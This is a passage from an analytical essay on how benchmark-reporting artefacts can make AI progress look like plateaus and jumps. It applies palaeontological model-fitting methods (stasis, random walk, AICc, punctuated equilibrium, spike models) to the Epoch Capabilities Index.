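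The version that Arena ranked could also differ from the one Meta released. Arena said Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Willison also criticised Arena's first response to the paper for ignoring the unpublished scores.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows companies to test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. But if a company releases a model after such testing, the model's score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. This should remove most of the luck, but outsiders still can't see how many versions the company tried.

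### Choosing which tests to report

Companies also choose which benchmarks to report. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks. Once a company's models did well on a benchmark, the company tended to report it less often for later models or drop it. The record then stays where it was, as happened with MMLU.

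Outsiders rarely check published scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Among 181 groups of results in which several organisations had used the same measure, 52% contained scores that differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for sampling error. But an analyst who always keeps the higher score will favour the more generous test setup, and may mistake a change of setup for progress.

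### Leaked questions and practice

*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that AI researchers have usually put test questions online for everyone, although in statistical theory they should be locked away. A model may then learn the answers from its training data.

Suppose that a model can solve 40% of the questions on a test. Its successor is no better at solving them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It gets that fifth right and 40% of the rest:

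20% + 0.8 × 40% = 52%

The leak produces a false jump of 12 points. It also makes later progress look slower, because better problem-solving now raises the score only on the remaining four fifths of the questions. If the memorised share grew gradually from model to model, the leak would look like faster progress instead of a jump.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found direct signs of memorisation, but such evidence is rare. Deveci and Ataman write that usually nobody knows whether quick saturation comes mainly from better models or from leaked questions.

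Training on similar material can raise a score even if no test questions leak. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts resembling those on Chatbot Arena. Its win rate was 23.5% without Arena data and 49.9% when such data made up 70% of the mixture. Performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objects that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters.

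Comparing scores on public questions with scores on similar private ones can reveal both problems. If scores jump only on the public questions, memorisation is a likely cause. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) keeps a private set for this purpose. Artificial Analysis (2026) also includes unpublished test data in its index and plans to increase the share in the next version.

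### More computing power per question

Models often score higher when they can work longer on each question. If ARC Prize had tested GPT-6 Astra on the Standard harness only at low effort, and an equally good successor at maximum effort, the history of ARC-AGI-3 would show a jump of 45 points.

The Epoch Capabilities Index can't separate the two causes, because it combines results from different effort settings into one value per model. Epoch AI's table gives GPT-5.5 the same value, 158.63, at low and extra-high effort. The index's faster rise since 2024 may therefore partly reflect larger budgets.

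The rise is real as a measure of what AI systems can do at any price, but part of it comes from the budget rather than from improvements in the models themselves.

### Old models and new tests

The people who introduce a test often run only current models on it. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a set of 85 questions about images, with scores for six recent models. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% with or without the images. As with ARC-AGI-3, there are no scores for earlier models, so we cannot tell whether a long plateau came before these results.

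Missing results also complicate comparisons between generations. Epoch AI compared the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with that from GPT-4 to GPT-5, using the benchmarks people cared about in each period, and found dramatic improvements both times. But people tend to care about tests that current models are starting to solve, so each new generation is likely to look like a big step on the tests of its time.

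### How tests come and go

Most new tests have low scores at first because their designers want them to be hard. Phan and colleagues tried each question proposed for Humanity's Last Exam on leading models and rejected those the models could answer, which partly explains the low initial scores.

This kind of selection can make scores rise even if models don't improve. Suppose a model can never solve half of the questions, and solves each of the others 40% of the time. If the authors try every question once and keep only the ones the model fails, 80 out of 100 remain on average. On a second attempt, the model would solve about 12 of those 80, so its score on them would rise from 0% to 15%.

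Removing the questions that the models used for selection got right also puts those models at a disadvantage. A new model with the same overall ability but different strengths would score higher, and this could look like progress. Models do differ in their strengths, as on ActiveVision, where the sets of questions that the six models solved overlapped only weakly.

Developers drop a test once their models do well on it. Of the 52 benchmarks that Deveci and Ataman studied, 27 had a score of at least 80%. All but two of the other 25 were from 2024 or 2025. They conclude that older benchmarks saturate quickly. That is probably right, but the study covers only benchmarks that three leading companies chose to report, so a test that never became useful to them would not appear.

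Attention is also uneven among the tests that survive. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* found that researchers concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020, and Ott and colleagues found that many benchmarks never came into wide use. The best-known histories therefore come mostly from tests that were hard enough to interest people at first and then showed enough progress to keep their attention. A low start followed by a fast rise is probably more common in these histories than it would be across all the tasks people could have measured.

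### Which way the artefacts push

Record-keeping mostly adds steps, which favours the view that progress comes in plateaus and jumps. But some of the same practices can hide a real jump:

| Practice | False jump | False plateau | How it could hide a real jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only records | a lucky score | the wait for the next record | an earlier lucky score makes the jump look smaller |
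| Waiting a long time between releases | months of progress on one date | the months without a release | a sudden gain looks like accumulated progress |
| Publishing the best of many versions | an inflated score | later models have to beat that score | an inflated earlier score makes the jump look smaller |
| Dropping a test | none | the old record stands | the jump happens after reporting stops |
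| Leaking questions | memorised answers | less room for later gains | scores are already near the ceiling |
| Changing the computing power per question | a higher budget | a lower budget offsets a better model | a much better model gets a smaller budget |
| Testing only current models | none | none | the jump happened before the test existed |
| Selecting questions that models fail | new models with different strengths | none | the new test excludes what models have just learned to do |

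These errors can also combine. After a long wait, a company might release a model that uses more computing power per question and publish only its best version. The rise in the score would then mix real progress with several artefacts, and readers could not tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

### What a sound series must record

A date, a model name and a score aren't enough to separate these effects. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. They also compared 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outside party had reported results, and found that the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings.

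For each result, a sound series should include the exact versions of the model, the test and the harness, along with the effort setting, the number of tokens and the cost per question. It should also state who ran the test, when the result was first published, when the public could first use the model, and whether the tested version was the same as the released one. It should include answers to individual questions so that readers can estimate noise and recalculate scores if a question turns out to be faulty.

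A series of benchmark scores should include results that set no record. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that results below the best score captured an important part of the activity on a benchmark. A complete series would also count unpublished attempts and distinguish models that nobody tested from models whose scores a developer withheld. To check for leaked questions, it would need the date the questions became public, the date the model's training data ended, and separate scores on public and private questions.

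When a test changes, evaluators should run old models on the new version where possible and keep the old scores available. For example, when Arena changed how it measures the reliability of models that use a command line, it used its *Leaderboard Changelog* to explain why, warn that many models had moved in the ranking, and promise to provide past scores recalculated with the new method.

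## Statistical tests for stasis, drift, trend and jump from the study of fossils

Even a complete record of models, dates and settings does not settle whether a series of scores contains plateaus and jumps. Palaeontologists have argued for decades about the same kind of data. A fossil series is also a set of dated measurements, giving the average of a trait, such as the width of a snail's shell, in successive layers of rock.

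After Eldredge and Gould proposed punctuated equilibrium in 1972, specialists often reached opposite conclusions about the same fossil series. Reviews of the evidence disagreed just as much, because they counted specialists' verbal judgements and had no way to settle disputes about them. In his lecture *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, the palaeontologist Gene Hunt attributes these disagreements to the verbal models.

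The first statistical tests took an undirected random walk as the default. They counted a series as stasis if it moved less than a random walk would, and as a trend if it moved further or more consistently in one direction. But few series were long enough to rule out a random walk, so the tests had little influence. *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution* (Hunt, 2006) dropped the default and compared random walk, stasis and trend by how probable each model makes the data.

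### Four models in symbols

Each verbal idea first needs a formula. In the table, t is the time between two neighbouring values, and all the distributions are normal (bell-shaped):

| Model | Behaviour | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stasis | noise around a fixed level | each value: θ | ω |
| Undirected random walk | steps go up or down with equal chance | each change: 0 | σ²t |
| Walk with drift | steps lean one way on average | each change: μt | σ²t |
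| Punctuation | stasis at one level, then at another | each value: θ₁ before the shift, θ₂ after it | ω |

In the two walks, the change between two values is the sum of many small independent steps. The averages and variances of the steps add up, so the average and variance of the total change both grow in proportion to t. The typical distance from the expected path is the square root of the variance, so it is only twice as large after four years as after one.

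Stasis and a random walk lead to different forecasts after an unusual score. If a line of models has scored around 50 for a while and then scores 56, the best guess for the next score is still about 50 under stasis, 56 under an undirected walk, and a little above 56 under a walk with upward drift.

Hunt and Carrano (2010), in *Supplemental Material for Hunt and Carrano (2010)*, give the logarithm of the likelihood for a single step as

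log L = −½ ln(2πV) − (Δ − M)²/(2V)

where Δ is the observed change, and M and V are the mean and variance that the model predicts for it. The second term is a penalty for missing the observed change, relative to the scatter that the model allows. The first term stops a model from winning simply by allowing enormous scatter. Since the steps are independent, we can add up their values of log L. The best-fitting μ and σ² are those that give the highest total.

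Under stasis, M is θ minus the previous value, and V is ω. If the observed values have errors, the variance of those errors is added to V.

### What AICc charges for

A drifting walk always fits at least as well as an undirected one, because it can set μ to zero. To make the comparison fair, Hunt and others use AICc, which, like the Bayesian information criterion, charges for every adjustable number:

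AICc = −2 log L + 2K + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

K is the number of adjustable quantities and n is the number of observations. The model with the lowest total is preferred. The first two terms make up the ordinary criterion, AIC, and the third corrects for small samples. With eight steps, the full penalty (the second and third terms together) is 2.7 for one adjustable quantity, 6.4 for two, 12 for three and 21.3 for four. With a hundred steps, the penalty for four would be only 8.4.

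A difference of 2 units corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the model with the lower value, 4 units to about 7 to 1, and 10 units to about 150 to 1. These odds only compare the models on the list, so one will rank best even if none of them resembles what really happened.

A teaching example in MindTheGap's *Trait Evolution* fits nine models to a series of 21 samples. A random walk that settles into stasis has an AICc of 61.6 and a punctuation has 61.8, so the data can't distinguish a gradual, random walk to a new level from a sudden shift. They do rule out plain stasis (76.1) and a random walk with drift over the whole series (73.1).

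In that example, the punctuation has four adjustable numbers: two levels, one variance and, as with a bent line, the date of the shift.

The same approach can describe patterns that fit neither gradualism nor punctuated equilibrium. Specialists had described the fossil plankton *Globorotalia* as a case of "punctuated gradualism". Hunt (2008), in *Gradual or pulsed evolution*, found that the best-fitting model had two periods of stasis separated by a period of faster change with no inherent direction. Someone describing the pattern in words alone would probably have called the middle period a trend.

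### What hundreds of fossil series show

Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, fitted three models to more than 250 sequences and found that directional change was the best explanation in only 5%. Two larger compilations followed, one by Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard in 2015 and one by Kjetil Voje in 2016:

| | Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard | Voje |
|---|---|---|
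| Series | 709 | 450 |
| Stasis fits best | 38% | 34% |
| Directional trend fits best | 9% | 12% |
| Random walk or a more complex model fits best | 53% | 54% |

The two compilations share some of their series and use very similar methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Both show that sustained trends are uncommon, even though palaeontologists have probably published trends more readily than series without change. Stasis is common but fits best in well under half of the series. In the larger compilation, the share rises to 63% if it includes series with stasis in only part of their length, such as two flat stretches separated by a shift.

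The longer a series lasts, the less likely stasis is to be the best-supported model, because some change eventually accumulates. A benchmark that is useful for only two years could therefore easily look static. Noise can also look like stasis. In nearly half of the fossil series for which stasis was the best-supported model, errors in the measured averages were large enough to explain all the variation.

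Defenders of punctuated equilibrium object to the definition of stasis. Lieberman and Strotz (2025), in *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023*, point out that Eldredge and Gould required only that the oldest and youngest members of a species be statistically indistinguishable, not that the series show normally distributed noise around a steady mean. Many series that fit a random walk best hardly move, and would count as stasis by that standard. The objection is reasonable, and adopting the standard would raise the figures of 38% and 34%, though we can't tell by how much without reanalysing the series. But it would also make stasis easier to find in short or noisy data, where a real difference between the first and last values may not be statistically significant.

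In *Taking the temperature of punctuated equilibrium on its semicentennial*, Yacobucci, Schopf and Goldsmith (2025) surveyed 122 people, mostly palaeontologists and evolutionary biologists, and concluded that the respondents lacked a shared understanding of the theory. One common misconception may be that it requires change within a few generations. Yacobucci and her co-authors describe the bursts of change as typically lasting up to 1% to 10% of a species' total span. On a benchmark with a useful life of five years, that would be about three weeks to six months, so such a burst could include several model releases.

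Changes that fit a random walk well can still have causes. In simulations by Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard, a trait that simply followed a long-term temperature curve produced stasis, random walks and trends in proportions very similar to those in real fossils. Benchmark scores could likewise fit a random walk even if every step had a known cause, such as a larger training run or a new method.

### The textbook case that lost its support

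For years, the best-known example of punctuated equilibrium was *Metrarabdotos*, a genus of bryozoans (tiny, mostly marine animals that live in colonies). Alan Cheetham sampled its fossils in unusual detail and found small fluctuations within species and much larger differences between them. According to *The most popular textbook example of punctuated evolution debunked* (Røsjø, 2020), Gould called *Metrarabdotos* the "most meticulously documented" example ever presented.

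Voje and two colleagues reanalysed the data in 2020 and found that the result depended on how Cheetham had handled missing data and on his decision to combine continuous measurements with categorical traits. With different choices, the evidence for bursts disappeared, and Voje described the remaining pattern as gradual evolution before, during and after the formation of new species.

The word "debunked" in the title of Røsjø's article, which comes from Voje's own university, is probably too strong. The reanalysis removed the evidence for bursts in one genus, *Metrarabdotos*, but it does not show how common bursts are in others, or whether better data on this genus would reveal some.

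Indices of AI ability involve similar choices, because most models have scores on only a few of the benchmarks. Suppose an analyst filled each missing score with the average for models of the same generation. Models within a generation would then look more alike than they are, and the differences between generations would stand out more. The index would show steps even if ability had risen evenly. Ho and colleagues avoid this mistake by fitting only the scores that exist. But the case of *Metrarabdotos* suggests that combining data poorly can undermine a conclusion even when the raw data were carefully collected.

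### Why rates shrink as the interval grows

In 1981, the geologist Peter Sadler showed that sediment seems to accumulate more slowly when it is measured over longer periods. Philip Gingerich reported a similar pattern for rates of evolution in 1983. This happens because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. If a trait grows and then shrinks, it changes quickly over each short interval but hardly at all over the whole period.

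We can calculate the effect for the models above. The table gives the typical net change, ignoring its direction, divided by the interval. It assumes noise of 3 points under stasis, a walk that typically strays 6 points in a year, and a perfectly steady trend of 11.4 points a year:

| Interval | Stasis | Undirected walk | Steady trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| one month | 51 points a year | 21 points a year | 11.4 points a year |
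| one year | 4.2 | 6 | 11.4 |
| four years | 1.1 | 3 | 11.4 |

Under stasis, the net change is the same size over any interval, so the rate is inversely proportional to the interval. In a random walk, the net change grows with the square root of the interval, so the rate is inversely proportional to that square root. Only a steady trend has a rate that doesn't depend on the interval. The review *Approaches to Macroevolution* places fossil data between a random walk and stasis, closer to stasis.

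In the first row of the table, a series with no progress at all seems to move fastest. Comparing the pace over two months with the pace over two years is therefore misleading if either series contains noise. This is another reason to distrust the 67.4 points a year that an analyst obtained from the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In *Measuring rates of phenotypic evolution and the inseparability of tempo and mode*, Hunt proposes comparing fitted parameters instead of raw rates. For a walk with drift, these are μ and σ², which have the same meaning at every interval.

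### Why gaps look like jumps

Rock layers record time unevenly, because sediment may pile up quickly for a while, then stop accumulating or erode for hundreds of thousands of years. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* simulates fossil series with such gaps and finds that the time between neighbouring samples can vary by a factor of more than a thousand, from less than a thousand years where sediment accumulated fast to more than half a million years where there is a gap.

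Suppose a species' shell grows by 1 millimetre every 100,000 years. Samples 1,000 years apart differ by 0.01 millimetres, but samples on either side of a 500,000-year gap differ by 5 millimetres. A plot of the samples by their height in the rock will show a long flat stretch and a sudden jump, although the shell grew steadily throughout.

The likelihood formula accounts for this if the dates are right, because a longer interval t raises both the expected change and the scatter. Dates are much easier to find for AI models than for rocks, but mixing release and announcement dates can mislead. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, o3 scores 4.4 points higher than o1. That is a rate of 13 points a year from release to release, but about 530 points a year if we count from o1's release to o3's announcement three days later.

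Missing models have the same effect as missing rock, as in the incomplete database that Ott and colleagues used.

### Nine record models, eight steps

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better candidate for these methods than a single benchmark, because Epoch AI designed it to compare models over periods long enough to saturate single tests. The table lists nine of its record models from March 2023 to April 2026, with scores from Epoch AI:

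| Model | Release | Score | Gain | Days since previous | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | | | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.9 | 1.1 | 352 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 3.1 | 112 | 10.1 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 84 | 28.5 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.2 | 96 | 23.5 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 | 120 | 13.3 |
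| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 | 113 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 4.7 | 126 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | 6.6 | 133 | 18.0 |

The longest interval has the slowest rate, and the two shortest have the fastest. We would expect noisy measurements to produce this pattern, although a real burst in late 2024 would look the same.

For a random walk with drift, the best estimate of the drift μ is the total gain divided by the total time, which is 35.5 points over 3.11 years, or 11.4 points a year. The seven models in between don't affect this estimate, only that of σ², which is 28.6. The 95% interval for the drift is about 4 to 19 points a year. A longer history would narrow it, but more frequent releases would barely do so.

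The table below compares five models of the eight steps. The last allows the drift to change once, after Claude 3 Opus, from 1.1 to 16.0 points a year:

| Model | K | −2 log L | AIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stasis | 2 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| Punctuation, with the shift after o1-mini | 4 | 50.3 | 58.3 | 71.7 |
| Undirected walk | 1 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Walk with drift | 2 | 41.1 | 45.1 | 47.5 |
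| Drift with a break after the first step | 4 | 32.8 | 40.8 | 54.2 |

Stasis and a single punctuation fit poorly, as expected for a series that rises at every step. A random walk with drift fits better than an undirected one by 4.4 AICc units, or odds of about 9 to 1 in its favor.

The break is harder to judge. It fits much better than steady drift and wins by 4.3 units on AIC, but loses by 6.6 on AICc, which penalises its four parameters more heavily. If we had a reason to expect a break at that date before seeing the scores, we could leave the date out of the parameter count. The break's AICc would then be 44.8, and it would win by 2.7. On the Bayesian information criterion, the break wins by about 4 units even with the date counted.

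So the preferred model depends on the criterion. With 13 steps instead of eight, the same improvement in fit would have given the better-fitting model the best AICc as well.

The date of the break is uncertain too. A break after Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits almost as well as one after Claude 3 Opus, with a difference of only 0.6 in −2 log L. Eight steps therefore can't show whether the faster pace began in early 2024 or that summer, shortly before the first reasoning models.

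The choice of nine models also matters, because more than nine held the record. Adding six record holders from the same table (GPT-4 Turbo, the first Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro) gives 14 steps over the same three years. The best-fitting break is then in April 2024, and the model with that break beats steady drift by 1.3 units of AICc. However, many of the added steps are small and cover little time, such as the half point between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. AICc counts each of these as a full observation, although it may be mostly measurement error.

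### Fitting the method to AI scores

Percentage scores have a floor and a ceiling, which a random walk model ignores. The stasis model would fit the last four scores of the invented series (95, 96, 97 and 96%) well, so much of the stasis found in a survey of raw benchmark scores would only reflect saturation. Analysts should correct for the floor and ceiling before fitting these models.

Record series are a more serious problem because every step in them is upward, even without a trend. In an undirected walk, each step is equally likely to go up or down, so eight upward steps in a row have a probability of only 1 in 256. If eight equally spaced steps are all positive and their spread is as large as their average, AICc favors drift over the undirected walk by about 1.8 units. Selecting records may therefore account for part of the 4.4 units above.

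A fairer test would include models that set no record. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.1 scores 0.2 points lower than GPT-5, and Claude 2.1 scores 1.5 points lower than Claude 2. The series would still rise over three years, but the choice of models would no longer guarantee that result.

The fits above also ignore estimation error. The published interval is 7.8 points wide for o1 and 8.6 for o3. If these are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the gain of 4.4 points from o1 to o3 has a standard error of about 3 points. Under the fitted walk, steps over the same length of time would also scatter around the trend by about 3 points, so estimation error alone could account for most of the unevenness after the first year.

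The errors are probably not independent. One lucky score makes the step before it too large and the step after it too small. Two models tested on the same benchmarks also share any error in the estimated difficulty of those benchmarks, and this shared error partly cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Hunt and Carrano describe a method that can handle the first problem by fitting all the values of a series jointly. It assumes that the errors in those values are independent, so an analyst would have to extend it to handle shared errors.

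Even the list of record models can change between editions. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, about 2 points below the older Gemini 3 Pro. In the later edition it scores 153.8, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, so it became a record model months after its release.

The companies that make the models also share causes of progress. They buy similar chips, hire each other's researchers and copy successful methods, as they did with reasoning models. If we fitted the scores of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models separately and found a change of pace in each, the three results would not be independent confirmations. Fossil series from one region have the same problem when a change in climate affects every species there.

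Finally, the models being compared need to suit the subject. The fossil software *evoTS* includes an "accelerated-evolution model", in which the random steps grow larger but have no preferred direction. The debate about AI concerns the average step, or drift, which may be constant, change once or keep increasing. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves covers those possibilities, but it treats deviations from each curve as independent errors, whereas in a random walk each deviation carries over to all later scores.

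### The slow year after GPT-4

Most of the evidence for a break comes from the first of the eight steps. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, and the model that overtook it was only 1.1 points better. The best public score barely rose that year, but the field as a whole may still have been improving.

The scores of OpenAI's own models did stay nearly flat. A version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 scored 127.6, just 1.8 points more than the original GPT-4 had scored almost 13 months earlier. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 4.1 points less than the original.

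Anthropic's models improved much faster. Claude 2 scored 119.4 in July 2023 and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.9 less than eight months later, a rate of 11.8 points a year, close to the average for the whole series. A general halt in progress should have slowed Anthropic too. It seems more likely that OpenAI had an early lead and the record did not rise while a competitor caught up.

The evidence for a break depends on which model starts the series. If we start with Claude 2 instead of GPT-4 and keep the other eight models, the drift is 15.1 points a year, and the best possible break improves −2 log L by only 2.1, too little to justify a break even under plain AIC. Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may therefore come from starting the series with an exceptional model, just after what may have been a large jump. The public index has no scores from before 2023 to show the size of any such jump,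 and Epoch AI had to add an older estimate for GPT-3.5 to extend its curve comparison back to March 2022.

But replacing GPT-4 with Claude 2 favours a finding of steady progress. Companies that are behind can often improve faster than the leader because they know what is possible and can copy others' methods, so Anthropic's pace in 2023 may overstate how fast the best possible models were improving. Claude 2's score is also uncertain, with an interval from 115.7 to 125.4. At the upper end, Anthropic would have gained only 1.5 points by February 2024, and progress that year would again look slow.

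## Model families and tests for bursts of change at branching points

Swapping GPT-4 for Claude 2 changes the result so much because the record series links several companies' models as if each descended from the one before. Tests for a single line of fossils assume a single line of descent, so they can't address the second claim of punctuated equilibrium, that species change mostly when lineages split. Biologists test this claim using family trees instead. A family tree also helps in working out how much evidence a group of related models provides.

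### Thirty releases from three families

Suppose three companies adopt a new training method, and each then releases ten models that score well above the old trend. These thirty results are weaker evidence of a jump than thirty independent results would be, because the models in a family share much of their training data and code, and some may start from the same trained network. If one model benefited from a lucky choice of data, the others in its family probably did too.

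If each family has m models whose scores have a correlation of r, then n models tell us about as much about the average as

n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent models would. With 30 models in families of ten, that is 5.5 models for a correlation of 0.5, and 3.3 for a correlation of 0.9. Even three may be too many if the companies copied the method from each other.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. It found a significant resemblance between models in the same family.

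### Correcting for shared ancestry

Biologists face the same problem when they compare species. Their standard correction uses a family tree and, in the simplest case, assumes that traits follow a random walk along its branches. Under that assumption, the covariance between two species' trait values is proportional to the length of evolutionary history they share.

In an invented example, six models share a common ancestor that is four years old. Two lines split from it immediately, and three years later each line split into three models. Scores follow a random walk whose variance grows by 4 points² a year. The three models in one line (family A) use a new training method, and their average score is 8 points higher than that of the other three (family B), which don't use it.

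The 8-point lead is within the noise, because the two lines drifted apart for three years before the six models existed, and would have done so without the new method. This drift adds a variance of 12 to each family's average, and the scatter among its three models adds 4/3. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(2 × (12 + 4/3)), or 5.2 points. If the noise is estimated only from the scatter within each family, as in an ordinary comparison, the earlier drift is left out. That scatter is typically 2 points after one year of separate development, so the standard error comes out at 2 × √(1/3 + 1/3), or 1.6 points, and the lead wrongly looks like overwhelming evidence.

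Adding more models from the same families hardly reduces the standard error. With ten models in each family instead of three, the ordinary calculation gives a standard error of 0.9 points, but the real one is still 5.0.

A different choice of six models would help much more. Suppose three lines each split a year ago into one model with the new method and one without. The two models in a pair share all their earlier history, so its effect cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. The average of the three differences has a standard error of 1.6 points, and in this case that figure is correct.

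Real trees are rarely this simple. The usual method, phylogenetic generalised least squares, is a regression that accounts for the expected overlap between every pair of species, so it doesn't count shared history again for each descendant.

### Do lineages with more splits change more?

The older test for bursts regresses the amount each species has changed on the number of splits in its past. All living species in a tree have had the same time to change since their common ancestor, so if change is gradual, the number of splits shouldn't matter. If every split brings a burst of change, species with more splits in their past should have changed more.

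In the following invented tree, species d splits off at the start, c after 4 million years, and a and b part after 8. Each lineage gradually accumulates one change per million years, and every new branch begins with a burst of one extra change:

| Species | Splits on its path | Gradual change in 10 million years | Change at splits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| b | 3 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
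| c | 2 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| d | 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

The test fits

total change = g + β × number of splits

where g is the gradual part and β is the burst at each split. Here β is 1, and without bursts it would be 0. The tree has six branches with a combined length of 28 million years, so bursts account for 6 of 34 changes, or 18%.

*Large punctuational contribution of speciation to evolutionary divergence at the molecular level* (Meade, Venditti and Pagel, 2006) attributed about 22% of the changes in DNA to bursts. *Languages Evolve in Punctuational Bursts* (Atkinson, Meade and colleagues, 2008) applied the test to basic vocabulary and attributed 31% of the changes to bursts in the Bantu languages, 21% in Indo-European and 9.5% in Austronesian.

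### An artefact that looks like a burst

Researchers infer the changes along a branch from the differences between species, so they can miss changes that undo each other. If a letter of DNA changes from A to G and later back to A, a lineage without side branches shows no change. But if a side branch split off in between and kept the G, researchers can infer both changes. Lineages with more known splits therefore appear to have changed more, even if every lineage changed at the same rate.

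This is the node-density artefact, and it produces the same pattern that counts as evidence of bursts in the test. *The likelihood node density effect and consequences for evolutionary studies* (Hugall and Lee, 2007) reports simulations in which underestimating the total length of the tree by only 10% was enough to produce the artefact in at least 80% of cases.

The delta test checks for the node-density artefact. *Detecting the node-density artifact in phylogeny reconstruction* (Venditti, Meade and Pagel, 2006) found that the test caught 94.4% of cases in simulated data. *Punctuational evolution is pervasive in distal site metastatic colonization* (Butler, Amend and colleagues, 2025), a study of lung cancer in mice, found apparent bursts in 18 of 26 cell lineages, but eight of the 18 had to be excluded because they had the artefact.

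The 22% figure comes from an analysis that tried to remove the artefact, but biologists still disagree about how important such bursts are, according to *Investigating the reliability of molecular estimates of evolutionary time*.

### The spike model

The older test takes a finished tree as given, and the method that produced the tree usually assumed gradual change. Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, estimate the tree and the bursts together. Their data are discrete characters, such as the letters of a protein or the presence of a fin. For each branch, the expected amount of change per character is

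d = cτr + s

The first part is gradual change, where c is the average rate for the whole tree, τ is the duration of the branch, and r is the branch's relative rate, which averages 1 but varies between branches. The second part, s, is the "spike", an amount of change that comes with the split and doesn't depend on how long the branch lasts.

A branch may also hide splits that nobody knows about, because one of the two new lineages died out or left no sample. Douglas and colleagues call these side branches "stubs" and assume that each adds a spike of its own. The expected number of stubs on a branch is

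E = ∫ 2λp₀(t) dt

where λ is the rate at which lineages split and p₀(t) is the chance that a lineage alive at time t has no descendants in the data. The 2 is there because either of the two new lineages could be the lost one. Older branches tend to have more stubs, since their side branches had more time to die out.

Suppose a branch lasts 10 million years, the average rate is 0.002 changes per character per million years, and the branch changes 1.5 times as fast as average. Its gradual change is 0.002 × 10 × 1.5, or 0.03. If spikes average 0.02 and the branch has two stubs, we expect three spikes, which add 0.06. The total is 0.09, or about nine changes per 100 characters, and two thirds of that change comes from splits. The share from splits for the whole tree is the sum of the spikes on all branches divided by the total change.

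The model includes a switch that turns all the spikes on or off, with even odds at the start, to test whether they are needed. A computer then samples a huge number of combinations of trees and parameter values, visiting each roughly in proportion to its probability. If the switch is on in 91% of the visits, the odds in favour of spikes are 10 to 1, which the researchers count as strong support. Like AICc, this procedure penalises parameters that don't improve the fit enough.

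### Enzymes, squid and languages

Douglas and colleagues looked closely at three datasets, and the switch was on in essentially every visit for all of them:

| Dataset | Characters | Average spike (changes per character) | Share of change at splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes that cells need to build proteins (142 sequences) | 494 positions in the protein | 0.088 | 27% |
| Cephalopods, such as squid and octopuses (27 living species, 52 fossils) | 153 body traits | 0.045 | 99% |
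| Indo-European languages (109 living, 52 ancient) | 4,990 sets of related words | 0.0012 | 24% |

For cephalopods, the model estimates that fewer than two of the 153 traits would change gradually in 500 million years, whereas about seven changed at an average split. The language figure is close to the 21% that Atkinson and colleagues found with the older test. Small spikes can add up to a large share, as they do for languages, if there are many splits and little gradual change.

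Simulations suggest that the method is more likely to be inconclusive than wrong. The researchers generated data with and without spikes (of about 0.01 on average) and tested whether the method could tell them apart. It identified the correct model in 150 of 200 cases with 500 characters, 81 with 100 characters, and 13 with 20 characters. All the other results were inconclusive. Errors were still rare when the researchers deliberately used unsuitable starting assumptions.

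### How far to trust the 99%

The results from real data are less reassuring than those from simulations. The model needs prior assumptions about the size and variability of spikes, and the data contained no information about their variability. The researchers recommend assuming an average spike of around 0.01 when nothing else is known, partly because they and others had found values of that order.

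The stubs caused an error in the nautilus lineage. The living nautilus has the same body form as its fossil ancestor near the root of the tree, yet the model gave its lineage a large amount of sudden change, which Douglas and colleagues call a false positive. The tree required many stubs on that long branch, and the model assumes a spike at every stub. This assumption is wrong for a lineage that often splits without changing, so the model can infer change that never happened from missing species.

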